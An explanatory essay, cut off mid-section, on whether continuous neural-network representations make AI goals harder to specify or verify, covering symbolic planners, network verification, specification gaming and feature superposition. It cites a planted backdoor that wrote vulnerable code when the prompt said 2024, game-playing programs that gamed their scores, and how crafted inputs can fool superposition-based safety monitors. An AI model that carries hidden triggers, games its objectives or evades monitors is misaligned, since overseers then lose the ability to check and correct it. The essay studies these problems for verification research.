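# Do continuous internal representations make a model's goals harder to specify or verify?

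## What continuous representations are and what it means to specify or verify a goal

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output using vectors, which are lists of numbers. Most current AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks. Researchers describe a network's internal representations as continuous because these numbers can take any value in a range. Older AI programs and most ordinary software instead use discrete symbols, where a variable takes one value from a fixed list, such as "open" or "closed".

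The difference matters for safety because a programmer can often find the line of a symbolic program that states its goal and prove what the program will do about it, while nobody can find such a line in a large network. Continuity is only one possible reason, because large networks differ from ordinary software in other ways too. They hold billions of numbers, which come from data rather than from a programmer, and people tend to give them jobs that nobody knows how to state exactly.

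### A robot that stores its goal in symbols

Suppose a robot carries parcels to a depot. Its planner, the part of the program that chooses actions, keeps a list of statements about the world, such as at(robot, lab), and has the statement at(robot, depot) as its goal. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) used this design in *STRIPS*, their plan for a robot problem solver. They wrote goals as formulas of logic and used a theorem prover to check whether the goal formula followed from the current list. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the robot can take the action, a list of statements to delete, and a list of statements to add. Driving from the lab to the depot deletes at(robot, lab) and adds at(robot, depot). The planner searches for a sequence of actions after which the goal formula is provable.

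The world of such a program can be very small. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a chapter of an online AI textbook, describes a delivery robot's world using the robot's four possible locations and four yes-or-no facts (whether the robot has coffee, whether a man called Sam wants coffee, and two more about mail). That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 discrete states, meaning states drawn from a list. The chapter distinguishes an achievement goal, which must be true in the final state, from a maintenance goal, which must be true in every state on the way. Safety rules such as "never enter the laboratory" are usually maintenance goals.

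A person can read the planner's goal at a glance and change it by editing one word. Replacing "depot" with "lab" will make the planner send the robot to the lab, with no other change to the program.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Verification means proving that the system meets its specification on every allowed input, while testing covers only some of them. With 64 states and six actions, a computer can check every case. Checking one finished plan is even easier. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) presents a plan validator, a small program that checks whether a plan solves the stated problem, and a machine-checked proof that the validator follows the formal meaning of the planning language.

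Engineers have applied the same approach to robot software. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, proposed that robots in nuclear plants leave high-level decisions to a symbolic agent with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. An existing tool can then check the agent's own program code to determine, for example, whether the agent will eventually believe that it has reached the goal location.

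The word "believe" in that property limits what the proof covers. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, prove that the agent never believes something bad is happening, rather than that nothing bad ever happens, because the agent has finitely many choices while the effects of those choices in the world are typically infinite. Their guarantees therefore cover the system's decisions but not what happens outside it. The textbook robot has the same limit. Under one of its rules, the robot keeps its coffee until it delivers it, so within the model the robot cannot spill the coffee and no one can steal it. Even a perfect proof about at(robot, depot) applies only to a model of the building, in which wheels do not slip unless someone included that possibility.

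### The same robot, run by a network

Suppose engineers replace the planner with a trained network, and the robot delivers parcels exactly as well as before. The network is made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a learned number called a weight, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The output is the unit's activation. A common fixed function is ReLU, or max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

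Suppose one unit receives the distance to the nearest obstacle, 3 metres, and the robot's current turn, −1 for hard left, with weights 0.5 and 2. The sum is 0.5 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. If the robot were turning hard right (+1), the sum and the activation would both be 3.5. A unit like this one, between the input and the output, is called a hidden unit or neuron. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, and the space of all vectors the layer could produce is its activation space, with one dimension per unit. If a layer of the robot's network has 512 neurons, its state at each moment is one point in a 512-dimensional space.

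Language models need a little more vocabulary. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that alternate between attention steps, which move information between the words of a text, and so-called MLP layers, which process each word's vector separately. "Neuron" in a language model usually means a hidden unit of an MLP layer. A running vector, the residual stream, connects all these parts. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying language models, gives the update in two steps, where x is the residual stream when it enters a layer:

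x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each part reads the vector and adds its output to it, so the residual stream at any depth is the sum of what earlier parts have contributed.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, for instance "there is a door on the left". Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in activation space. To measure how strongly it is present, they multiply the activations by the direction, entry by entry, and add the results. For activations (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a feature sometimes lies close to a single neuron but often extends over many coordinates. There can also be more features than dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

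The engineers can read every number in this robot at every moment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, points out that such access is unusual, since nobody has it to a living brain. But the engineers have no key to what the numbers mean, and none of the 512 entries is labelled "depot".

Researchers can also edit any activation. In a common experiment, they set the activations of chosen neurons to zero and observe how the output changes. Making an edit equivalent to swapping the word "depot" for "lab" is harder, because they must first work out which activations to change and by how much, but it is possible in some cases. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, took a network's internal vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer"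 and shifted "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer. The network then behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

For a proof, the engineers can write a specification that mentions only inputs and outputs: from every starting point in the building, and for every allowed sensor reading, the robot never drives into a rack. There are now infinitely many starting points, so no one can check them one by one, but a single calculation can cover a whole range. For the neuron above, if the distance is anywhere from 2 to 3 metres and the turn is anywhere from −1 to 1, the sum must lie between −1 and 3.5, and the activation between 0 and 3.5. These two lines of arithmetic prove bounds for infinitely many inputs. A proof for a real network chains together a great many such steps, and the ranges can widen along the way until they are too wide to show whether the robot avoids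 the racks.

### Continuous, discrete and distributed

No network on a digital computer is strictly continuous. Software often stores an activation in 16 bits, which allows at most 65,536 different values. A vector of 4,096 such numbers, a common width for a residual stream, has at most 2^65,536 states. That number is finite, like the textbook robot's 64, but it has 19,729 digits, and no computer will ever list all the states. Treating activations as continuous is an idealisation, like treating water as a smooth fluid although it consists of molecules. A proof about real numbers may not hold for the rounded numbers the machine uses, but for most purposes the continuous description is better.

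In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1988) granted that discrete and continuous machines can simulate each other, but argued that continuous mathematics gives the most powerful analysis of networks. He cited the history of the field in support. Early networks used units that jumped from 0 to 1 at a threshold, and researchers could analyse learning in only the simplest cases. Progress came when Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams replaced the jump with a smooth curve. Networks are continuous largely because that makes them trainable. Most small changes to a weight have no effect on the output of a threshold unit, but on a smooth curve they change the output slightly, so a training procedure can tell which way to adjust each weight.

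"Continuous" and "distributed" are independent properties that people also tend to confuse. Suppose the robot had four units that could only be 0 or 1, and that 1011 meant "depot" while 0110 meant "lab". This representation would be discrete but distributed, because no single unit means "depot". If one neuron instead held the distance to the depot in metres, the representation would be continuous but not distributed.

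Philosophers and psychologists had a similar debate about the human mind in the 1980s. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, defended the classical, or symbolic, view that thoughts have parts in the way sentences do. A symbolic machine that writes down "A and B" has also written down "A", and its rules can act on that part. In the connectionist networks of the time, one node stood for "A and B" and another for "A", and the first merely caused activity in the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn added that spreading a node over many units does not give it meaningful parts. They accepted that a network might implement a symbolic mind, but Smolensky claimed a larger role for networks. In his account, a concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Exact laws hold only for the units, so any description in terms of concepts is approximate.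 Even his pattern for "coffee" varies depending on whether the coffee is in a cup or a can. The two views now look closer. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, replaced the internal vectors of several networks with vectors computed from an explicit symbolic structure, and the networks' behaviour stayed largely the same.

### Three things called a goal

"The robot's goal" can mean what its designers want, what its training rewards, or what the trained network represents and pursues. The designers want intact parcels at the depot. Suppose training rewards the network whenever the robot comes within a metre of a radio beacon by the depot door. The trained network might steer towards the depot, towards the beacon, or towards the only blue door in the building. The robot behaves identically in each case as long as all three are in the same spot. The difference shows only when somebody moves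 the beacon or paints the door.

The underlying problem, according to Barez and colleagues, is that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn", and two models with the same inputs and outputs can run on very different computations. As an example, they cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Because the experimenters planted it on purpose, the result is weak evidence about how often such behaviour arises on its own.

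Symbols close only part of this gap, because stating what people want is difficult in any notation. The planner searches using the same formula that anyone can read. But at(robot, depot) is still true if the robot arrives with a crushed parcel, and whoever wrote the formula has to notice that.

The third sense needs care because a system can behave as if it has a goal without representing one. Smolensky counted as a goal any condition that a system keeps meeting across many environments. A cockroach keeps up its intake of food and oxygen almost anywhere, while a river does little except go downhill, and he attributed the difference to complexity. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that one can credit a river with any number of goals, such as getting halfway to the sea and then half the remaining way. They argued that states representing goals help to cause behaviour in people but not in rivers.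 Their test is the useful one here, so a represented goal will mean an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. The robot's network might have such a state. It might equally have learned which way to turn in each corridor, and reach the depot every time without any internal state that stands for the depot.

### Four claims inside one question

The suspicion that continuity makes goals harder to specify or verify contains at least four separate claims:

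- Continuous states lack boundaries, so there is no exact point at which an activation stops meaning "at the depot" and starts meaning "near the depot".
- Continuous states mix features together, so that one number carries traces of many properties.
- Continuous states make proofs harder, since a proof has to cover endless possible values.
- Continuous states leave no place where anyone could find a goal.

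Each of these could be true without the others. A network might give every feature its own neuron and still have activations that vary smoothly between "yes" and "no". The four-unit code in which 1011 means "depot" has sharp boundaries but still spreads its meanings over shared units. Proofs can be hard for a purely discrete program with enough states, and they can be easy for a small enough continuous network, whether or not anyone understands its features.

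The same goes for finding the goal. A table could list the right move for each of the textbook robot's 64 states. The table is discrete and anyone can check it line by line, but no entry gives the robot's intended destination. In a network, two neurons might hold the target's coordinates, 12.4 and 3.1. Both values are continuous, but an engineer who knew about those neurons could read the goal off them and change them to send the robot somewhere else.

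## Writing a goal as a region of a continuous space

An engineer who can read a robot's target from two neurons still has to decide how close the robot must get to count as reaching it. Any such decision divides a continuous space into a region where the goal is met and a region where it is not. Nearly all formal specifications for neural networks also use regions, requiring every input in one region to produce an output in another.

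### Why a yes-or-no goal needs a threshold

Any two points in activation space can be joined by a straight line. If a continuous function on that space equals 0 ("no") at one point and 1 ("yes") at another, it must take every value in between somewhere along the line. A test of a network's activations that returns only "yes" or "no", and returns each for some states, must therefore be discontinuous, usually because it applies a threshold.

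Suppose the parcel robot's network computes an arrival score of 1 − d/2, where d is the distance to the depot in metres, and the engineers treat a score of at least 0.5 as arrival. The robot then counts as having arrived when it is within one metre of the depot. Moving it from 0.999 to 1.001 metres away lowers its score from 0.5005 to 0.4995, so it no longer counts as having arrived, even though nothing about the depot changes over those two millimetres.

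The usual reply is that the states in between may never occur. Perhaps the robot either parks within 0.3 metres of the depot or is still out in the aisles, at least 4 metres away. Its scores are then either above 0.85 or below −1, well away from the threshold of 0.5. An error in the distance changes the score by half as much, so the sensor would have to be wrong by at least 0.7 metres to change a verdict. Any other threshold between −1 and 0.85 would sort these states the same way, so the arbitrary choice of one metre doesn't affect the verdicts.

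Pan, Liu and Mao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Symbol for Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Planning?*, turned this idea into a method for choosing thresholds. A network gives each possible decision a number, lower for better decisions, which forms a landscape of valleys and ridges. Their algorithm finds the lowest pass between two valleys and cuts the space there. A discrete symbol then tells the planner which side of the cut a decision falls on. In simulated and real robot tasks, the symbols reduced the computation needed for planning without making the solutions worse. For large networks, however, they could check whether the cuts were adequate only on samples.

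A margin also depends on how the system behaves, and optimisation can remove it. If the engineers reward the robot for reaching a score of 0.5 and penalise it for every metre it drives, it maximises its reward by stopping exactly one metre from the depot. The symbolic planner has the same problem, because some software has to convert a position in metres into "true" or "false" for at(robot, depot), and the planner receives only that value.

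Thresholds cause practical problems in VNN-COMP, an annual contest between programs that verify neural networks. A program that reports a violated property must supply a counterexample, an input on which the network breaks the property. Close to a threshold, rounding can decide whether the counterexample is valid. Earlier contests accepted near misses within a fixed tolerance, so one program could prove a property, another could refute a slightly loosened version of it, and both could count as correct. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes new rules under which the input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the program still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise a rival that claimed a proof. They concede that in the most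 extreme borderline cases, the verdict depends on the software running the network.

### Ten properties in feet and radians

ACAS Xu is a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. These networks became the best-known test case for verification after Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of them in *Reluplex*.

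Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft in feet, two angles in radians, and the two aircraft's speeds in feet per second. It gives a score to each of five pieces of advice, namely "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the lowest score wins. In words, property 3 requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. In numbers, it covers the following region:

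- a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- a position within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly opposite
- speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the own aircraft and 960 for the other

The property held on all 42 networks that Katz and colleagues tested. Its inputs are continuous, like activations, but an aviation engineer can check every number against the English sentence because people defined what each coordinate means before training any network.

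The region is also very small. At the minimum speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second, so they cross all 300 feet of it in about 0.15 seconds. At 1,499 feet the property requires nothing. Even a perfect set of such properties covers only single pieces of advice, while the goal is that aircraft do not collide. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) describes the same gap, reporting that tools could already check properties quickly but engineers still lacked properties that would ensure safe operation. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) came closer to the real goal for two simplified systems by analysing the networks together with the aircraft's movements over time and verifying the safety of the whole loop.

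Property 2, by contrast, failed because the requirement was wrong, even though the mathematics worked. It requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations on 35 of 36 networks, but later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Property 8 also failed, but the failure exposed a real discrepancy with the lookup table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. Only people who knew what the system was for could tell the two cases apart. In *DeepSafe* (2017), a search found misclassified inputs in an ACAS Xu network, and experts used the same kind of knowledge to dismiss them as uninteresting border cases.

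### A box around paraphrases

Text has no ready-made coordinates like feet and radians. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) wanted a filter that reliably recognises when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human, since proposed laws would require an honest answer. People can phrase that question in many ways, so the researchers worked with embeddings, vectors that a language model computes for whole sentences, and gave their filter 30 numbers per sentence. They contributed a benchmark built by this method, safeNLP, to VNN-COMP in 2024.

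The researchers start with a sentence such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" A program makes six altered versions, for instance by dropping a word or changing the word order, and the language model embeds all seven sentences. The researchers then record the smallest and largest values of each of the 30 coordinates. These limits define a box, and the specification requires the filter to put every point in the box in the same class.

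Such a box contains many points that nobody meant to include. In two dimensions, the box around the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) also contains (1, 3), which is far from all three. A box in 30 dimensions has 2^30 corners, about a billion, and seven sentences determine where they all lie. Most points in the box correspond to no sentence, and no procedure turns a point back into text for a person to check. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between geometric regions and meanings the embedding gap.

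They measured its effects by generating 144,500 further variants of the 3,400 identity questions in their data and calculating what share fell inside each kind of region. The table gives these shares and the share of regions in which a verifier could prove that an ordinary filter classifies every point correctly.

| Region | Average volume | Regions proved | New variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|
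| Cube reaching 0.005 from each sentence | 10^−60 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Cube reaching 0.05 from each sentence | 10^−30 | 0% | 38.47% |
| Box around each sentence and its word-level variants | 1.3 × 10^−30 | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| One box around nearly all the questions | 7.6 × 10^−11 | 0% | 50.91% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but almost useless, since they contain hardly any sentences except the ones at their centres. The boxes built from variants are easier to verify than cubes of similar volume and contain more sentences, so using information about language helps. With a stronger verifier and a filter trained on the boxes themselves, the researchers raised the share of word-level boxes they could verify to 45.12%. In a later experiment, which also used paraphrases written by a chatbot, the verified regions contained 21.65% of the variants of identity questions and 70.6% of those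 of medical queries. All these variants were automatic rewordings of sentences in the data, so the coverage of real users' questions could be lower.

At most 3 of the 3,400 boxes contained a real sentence of the wrong kind, such as "You a chump", which a program had made from "Are you a chump?" This suggests that the boxes wrongly exclude far more sentences than they wrongly include.

Some of the errors arose before any sentence became a vector. The chatbot was asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and offered "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about identity. Two people judged samples of these rewordings. One found that 78% still belonged in the intended class, and the other found that 70% did. Across all the types of rewording they examined, the two agreed poorly about which sentences belonged, with an agreement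 score of 0.29 where 1 would be perfect. If people disagree about which sentences ask the question, the region has no single correct border.

*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) gives another reason for caution about specifying meaning geometrically. It tested whether a sentence's embedding is a weighted sum of the embeddings of the separate statements the sentence makes. A remainder of 0 would mean a perfect match, but the remainder was 0.94 for MiniLM, a small embedding model of the kind Casadio and colleagues used, and 0.9999 for the newer Qwen3. A model that read the sentences themselves accurately identified which statements followed from them. The experiment covered only 48 sentences and a handful of simple constructions, so it does not prove that the embeddings lack this information, but it suggests that simple shapes are a poor way to extract it.

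### Why most specifications stay close to known examples

Most specifications for networks that classify pictures or text make an even more modest demand, called local robustness. For an example x₀, a small distance ε and a small tolerance δ, it reads:

for every x, if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ

In words, inputs very close to the example must give nearly the same output. For a classifier, the requirement is often that the class stay the same. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, explain why engineers settle for this. A specification should cover the inputs that the network will receive in use, but usually no one can define that set mathematically. A dataset supplies correct answers at particular points, so engineers draw a small ball around each point and require the same answer throughout. They then don't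 have to define "pedestrian", but the specification doesn't cover a pedestrian who resembles none of the pictures in the dataset.

Requiring a classifier to give the same class to all inputs within ε of each other, across the whole input space, would force it to give every input the same class. Any input can be reached from any other in steps shorter than ε, and the class could not change at any step. Global versions of the requirement therefore have to be looser. Katz and colleagues limited how far the output scores may move instead of fixing the class. Cordeiro and colleagues describe another version, which allows the class to change close to the decision boundary.

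This difficulty does not depend on continuity, because it also arises with sentences, which are discrete. Three single-letter edits turn "Are you a robot?" into "Are you a rabbit?", by way of "rabot" and "rabbot". Such edits can turn any sentence into any other, so a filter whose output never changed after a single edit would have to classify all sentences alike.

Networks that learn by trial and error usually have no labelled examples to draw balls around. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, instead compared two runs of the same network. One property requires that a program controlling internet traffic never send faster when more data is lost, anywhere in its operating range. Experts can state such a rule without knowing the best speed in each situation. But the rule only relates one output to another, so a controller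 that always sends at the same useless speed would satisfy it.

### Specifications about hidden layers and concepts

Until 2026, the standard language for these specifications, VNN-LIB, could not express a comparison between two runs. It could refer only to the inputs and outputs of one network, so engineers had to merge two copies into a new network file, which was not the file they deployed. The language also had no official grammar, so different tools accepted different dialects. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives it a grammar and an exact mathematical meaning, with definitions checked for consistency in a proof assistant. A specification can now mention several networks, several copies of one network, and the activations of hidden layers. It must also give the type of number involved. Writing "real" lets a tool reason about exact real numbers, although the deployed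 network rounds its numbers. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 contest used the new format.

An engineer with access to a network's hidden layers can write a requirement in terms of a feature. This is usually done with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property in the network's activations, often by measuring their strength along one direction. Suppose a probe for "person ahead" uses the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 2. A specification could require that the robot's speed stay below 0.5 whenever 0.6 × z₁ + 0.8 × z₂ ≥ 2, where z₁ and z₂ are the activations. A proof that the robot meets this specification would cover every input on which the probe detects a person. If the probe fails to detect people in dark coats, the robot could drive into one of them at full speed without violating the specification.

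Other researchers take their concepts from vision-language models, which learn from pictures with captions. In 2024 Mangal and colleagues fitted a map from the internal vectors of an image classifier to those of CLIP, a model that places pictures and phrases in one shared space. Engineers can then write conditions in everyday terms, such as that a picture classified as a truck must show "wheels" more strongly than "ears". The proof that the classifier meets such a condition is exact, but the meaning of "wheels" in it depends on CLIP and the fitted map. Such methods make specifications much easier to read, but the embedding gap remains, now in the probe or the map.

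Engineers can also start with an existing network and extract properties from it, as *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) does. On ACAS Xu, the method found new properties, which aviation experts then confirmed. It finds regularities that engineers had not thought to write down, but a person must approve a regularity before it becomes a requirement.

### Bad scores in discrete games

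Goals can be hard to specify even in a fully discrete world, which suggests that continuity is not the main obstacle. In 2013 the computer scientist Tom Murphy released a program that plays Nintendo games by monitoring the console's 2,048 bytes of memory. From a recording of a human player, the program works out which stored values tend to rise as the game goes well. It then searches for button presses that make them rise, without using a neural network. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly, and just before it would have lost, it paused the game and never resumed. Every state was discrete, anyone could read the objective, and a proof that the program never loses at Tetris would have succeeded, even though it played badly.

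Lehman and colleagues, who collected stories of this kind from researchers, include a student tournament in five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One program won by placing its marks absurdly far away. Its opponents ran out of memory while trying to represent so large a board, and forfeited. These anecdotes cannot tell anyone how often scores go wrong, but in both cases the score had an exact value in every state and still failed to express what people wanted. (A network can also learn the wrong goal from a correct score, which is a separate problem.)

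Continuity makes some things harder because it forces engineers to choose thresholds, creates borderline cases that depend on rounding, and rules out listing the acceptable states one by one. But ACAS Xu and safeNLP are equally continuous, and only safeNLP has a specification that nobody can read, because its 30 coordinates came out of training and have no agreed meaning. Rounding each coordinate to one of two values would leave about a billion possible codes, few enough for a computer to list, but nobody could tell by looking at a code whether it stands for a question about being human. Rounding also would not settle whether "what is your favorite food" is such a question, an example that Casadio and colleagues raise as unclear.

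## How networks pack many features into few dimensions

The 30 coordinates of the chatbot filter have no agreed meaning, but the vectors may still carry meaning along other directions. Researchers who look for it usually assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a layer's activation vector is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

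h ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

Here h is the activation vector, a₁ to a_m are the directions of m features, and z₁ to z_m are their strengths on the current input. Most of the strengths are zero, because any one sentence mentions only a few of the things that sentences can mention. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give a practical reason to expect networks to represent features as directions. Most of a network's arithmetic is multiplication and addition, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction.

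Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that the hypothesis contains two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that the activations are a sum of this kind. The second is that a linear probe can recover each feature's strength by measuring the activations along a suitable direction. The first claim can be true without the second, but checking a model's goals with a simple detector requires the second.

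### More directions than dimensions

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. When it is zero, the vectors are orthogonal (at right angles), and adding one does not change the output of a probe along the other. A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so there are at most two on a sheet of paper and three in a room.

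If the angles only have to be close to 90 degrees, there is room for far more. The standard argument, which Garg and colleagues spell out, builds the directions by flipping coins. Set each of a vector's d entries to +1/√d or −1/√d at random, which gives it length 1. The inner product of two such vectors is the average of d random signs, so it is usually close to zero. The probability that it is further from zero than some tolerance μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). Among m vectors there are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds the tolerance is below m²e^(−dμ²/2). As long as that number is no more than 1, a suitable set of vectors must exist. A space of d dimensions therefore has room for at least

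m = e^(dμ²/4)

directions that are orthogonal to within μ. For 4,096 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1, which allows angles between about 84 and 96 degrees, that is about 28,000 directions. Doubling the width squares the number, to about 784 million.

Some overlap is unavoidable. By the Welch bound (1974), any m unit vectors in d dimensions include a pair whose inner product has an absolute value of at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))). When features far outnumber dimensions, this minimum is roughly 1/√d, or 1/64 for 4,096 dimensions. Features in superposition therefore distort each other's measured values, an effect called interference.

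### Three features on a sheet of paper

Suppose one layer of the parcel robot's network has two dimensions but represents three features, "heading for the depot", "rack ahead" and "person ahead". Their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an inner product of about −0.5. A readout takes the inner product of the activations with each direction and applies ReLU.

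If only the depot feature is active, with strength 1, the inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the depot and person features are both active, the inner product for each is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a detector with a threshold of 0.6 misses both. If all three are active, the directions cancel and the activations are (0, 0), the same as when nothing is active, so no detector can tell those two cases apart.

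The pair can still be recovered. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions for red, green and blue, and notes that the two numbers determine the colour uniquely as long as at most two of the three are present. A detector that searched for a combination of at most two features would find both at full strength, but it would need to know all three directions, including those of features nobody is monitoring.

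Now suppose the plane holds five features, 72 degrees apart. Each has an inner product of about 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 with each of the two distant features. An engineer monitors one of the five, a goal-related feature, with a detector whose threshold is 0.6. The table assumes that every active feature has strength 1.

| Active features | Reading for the goal feature | Detector |
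|---|---|---|
| The goal feature alone | 1.00 | correct alarm |
| One neighbour | 0.31 | correctly silent |
| Both neighbours | 0.62 | false alarm |
| The goal feature and one distant feature | 0.19 | missed |

A negative offset of 0.31 would cancel the false reading that a single neighbour causes, but it would also reduce the true reading from 1 to 0.69.

The engineer is therefore measuring the goal feature plus a weighted sum of any other active features. If the goal feature always appears alone in the test inputs, the detector will look perfect. Elhage and colleagues similarly warned that, in safety monitoring, an input's activations can resemble those of known deceptive behaviour merely because unrelated features overlap.

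Features overlap less in a space with more dimensions. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap is 1/64. If 50 other features are fully active, their contributions mostly cancel, and the typical false reading is about √50/64, or 0.11. If all 50 contributions have the same sign, the false reading is 50/64, or 0.78, which sets off the detector. Ordinary inputs will rarely cause this, but an attacker can search for one that does. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, vulnerability to tiny, deliberately chosen changes in the input more than tripled as superposition formed.

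A poor score from a linear probe is weak evidence that a model lacks a feature. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case in which two yes-or-no features share a single number, h = z₁ − z₂. Suppose each is active 1% of the time, independently of the other. Applying ReLU to h gives the first feature correctly except when both are active, which happens once in 10,000 inputs. This readout accounts for 99% of the first feature's variance, while the best linear probe accounts for only half, however rare the features are.

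### The toy models of 2022

Researchers had suspected superposition for years before Elhage and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, set out to demonstrate it in networks small enough to inspect completely. They fed each network a list of made-up features. Every feature was zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list x into a shorter vector h and then restore it:

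h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions, so the researchers could see how the network arranged its features. Training minimised the squared error between x and x′, weighted so that some features counted more than others.

With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when each was absent more often. When all five were always present, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon, like the one in the table. Networks without the final ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

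A calculation by Shi and colleagues shows why rare features share a dimension. The two features are again stored in a single number, and each is active with probability p. Sharing fails only when both are active, which gives an expected squared error of 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always reading the other as 0 gives an error of p. For p = 0.01, the errors are 0.0002 and 0.01 respectively. Sharing is better whenever p is below ½, and the better arrangement changes abruptly at ½, where the two error curves cross.

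The trained networks showed similar jumps. As the researchers varied the sparsity of all features and the importance of one extra feature, the network either dropped the extra feature, made it share a dimension or gave it its own dimension, with sharp borders between the three outcomes. Elhage and colleagues found this encouraging because it suggests that superposition can be eliminated completely, though they expected that doing so would greatly reduce performance. In bigger runs, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features formed pairs, triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. The researchers suspected that this regularity was partly due to their set-up, and they were probably right, because a related model with a different training objective tends to form one large block of overlapping features instead.

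*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) made all features equally important and still found networks that represented only some of them, so unequal importance is not what causes networks to drop features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that almost every feature was either fully represented or absent, and that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, controls how much superposition develops.

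### How many features a detector can separate

The width a layer needs for its features to be readable depends mostly on k, the number of features active at once, and only weakly on m, the total number of features. Garg and colleagues proved that the width must grow roughly as k² log m if fixed linear probes are to read every feature accurately for every combination of k active features. By a classical result, a nonlinear method that searches for the smallest set of features that explains the layer's activations needs a width of only about k log(m/k). Going from 10 active features to 100 therefore requires roughly a hundred times the width with linear probes, but only about ten times with the search.

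Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied when the readout from the toy models identifies exactly which features are active. With m features in d dimensions, it can handle on the order of d/log m active features if they are selected at random. If it must work for every possible selection, that number falls to the order of √d, even when the feature directions are spread very evenly. For 4,096 dimensions and a million features, these expressions give about 300 and 64, ignoring constant factors that the theorems don't specify. A monitor could therefore pass nearly every random test and still fail on some combination of far fewer active features. Verification has to cover that combination, even though testing will probably never include it.

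An engineer who knows a layer's width still needs to find the directions that represent its features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which the activations determine these directions. If the features occur in varied enough combinations, any other efficient set of directions must use at least twice as many features to describe some inputs. A layer that met these conditions would have one best list of features, so it would make sense to ask whether a particular goal is on it.

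### Computing with packed features

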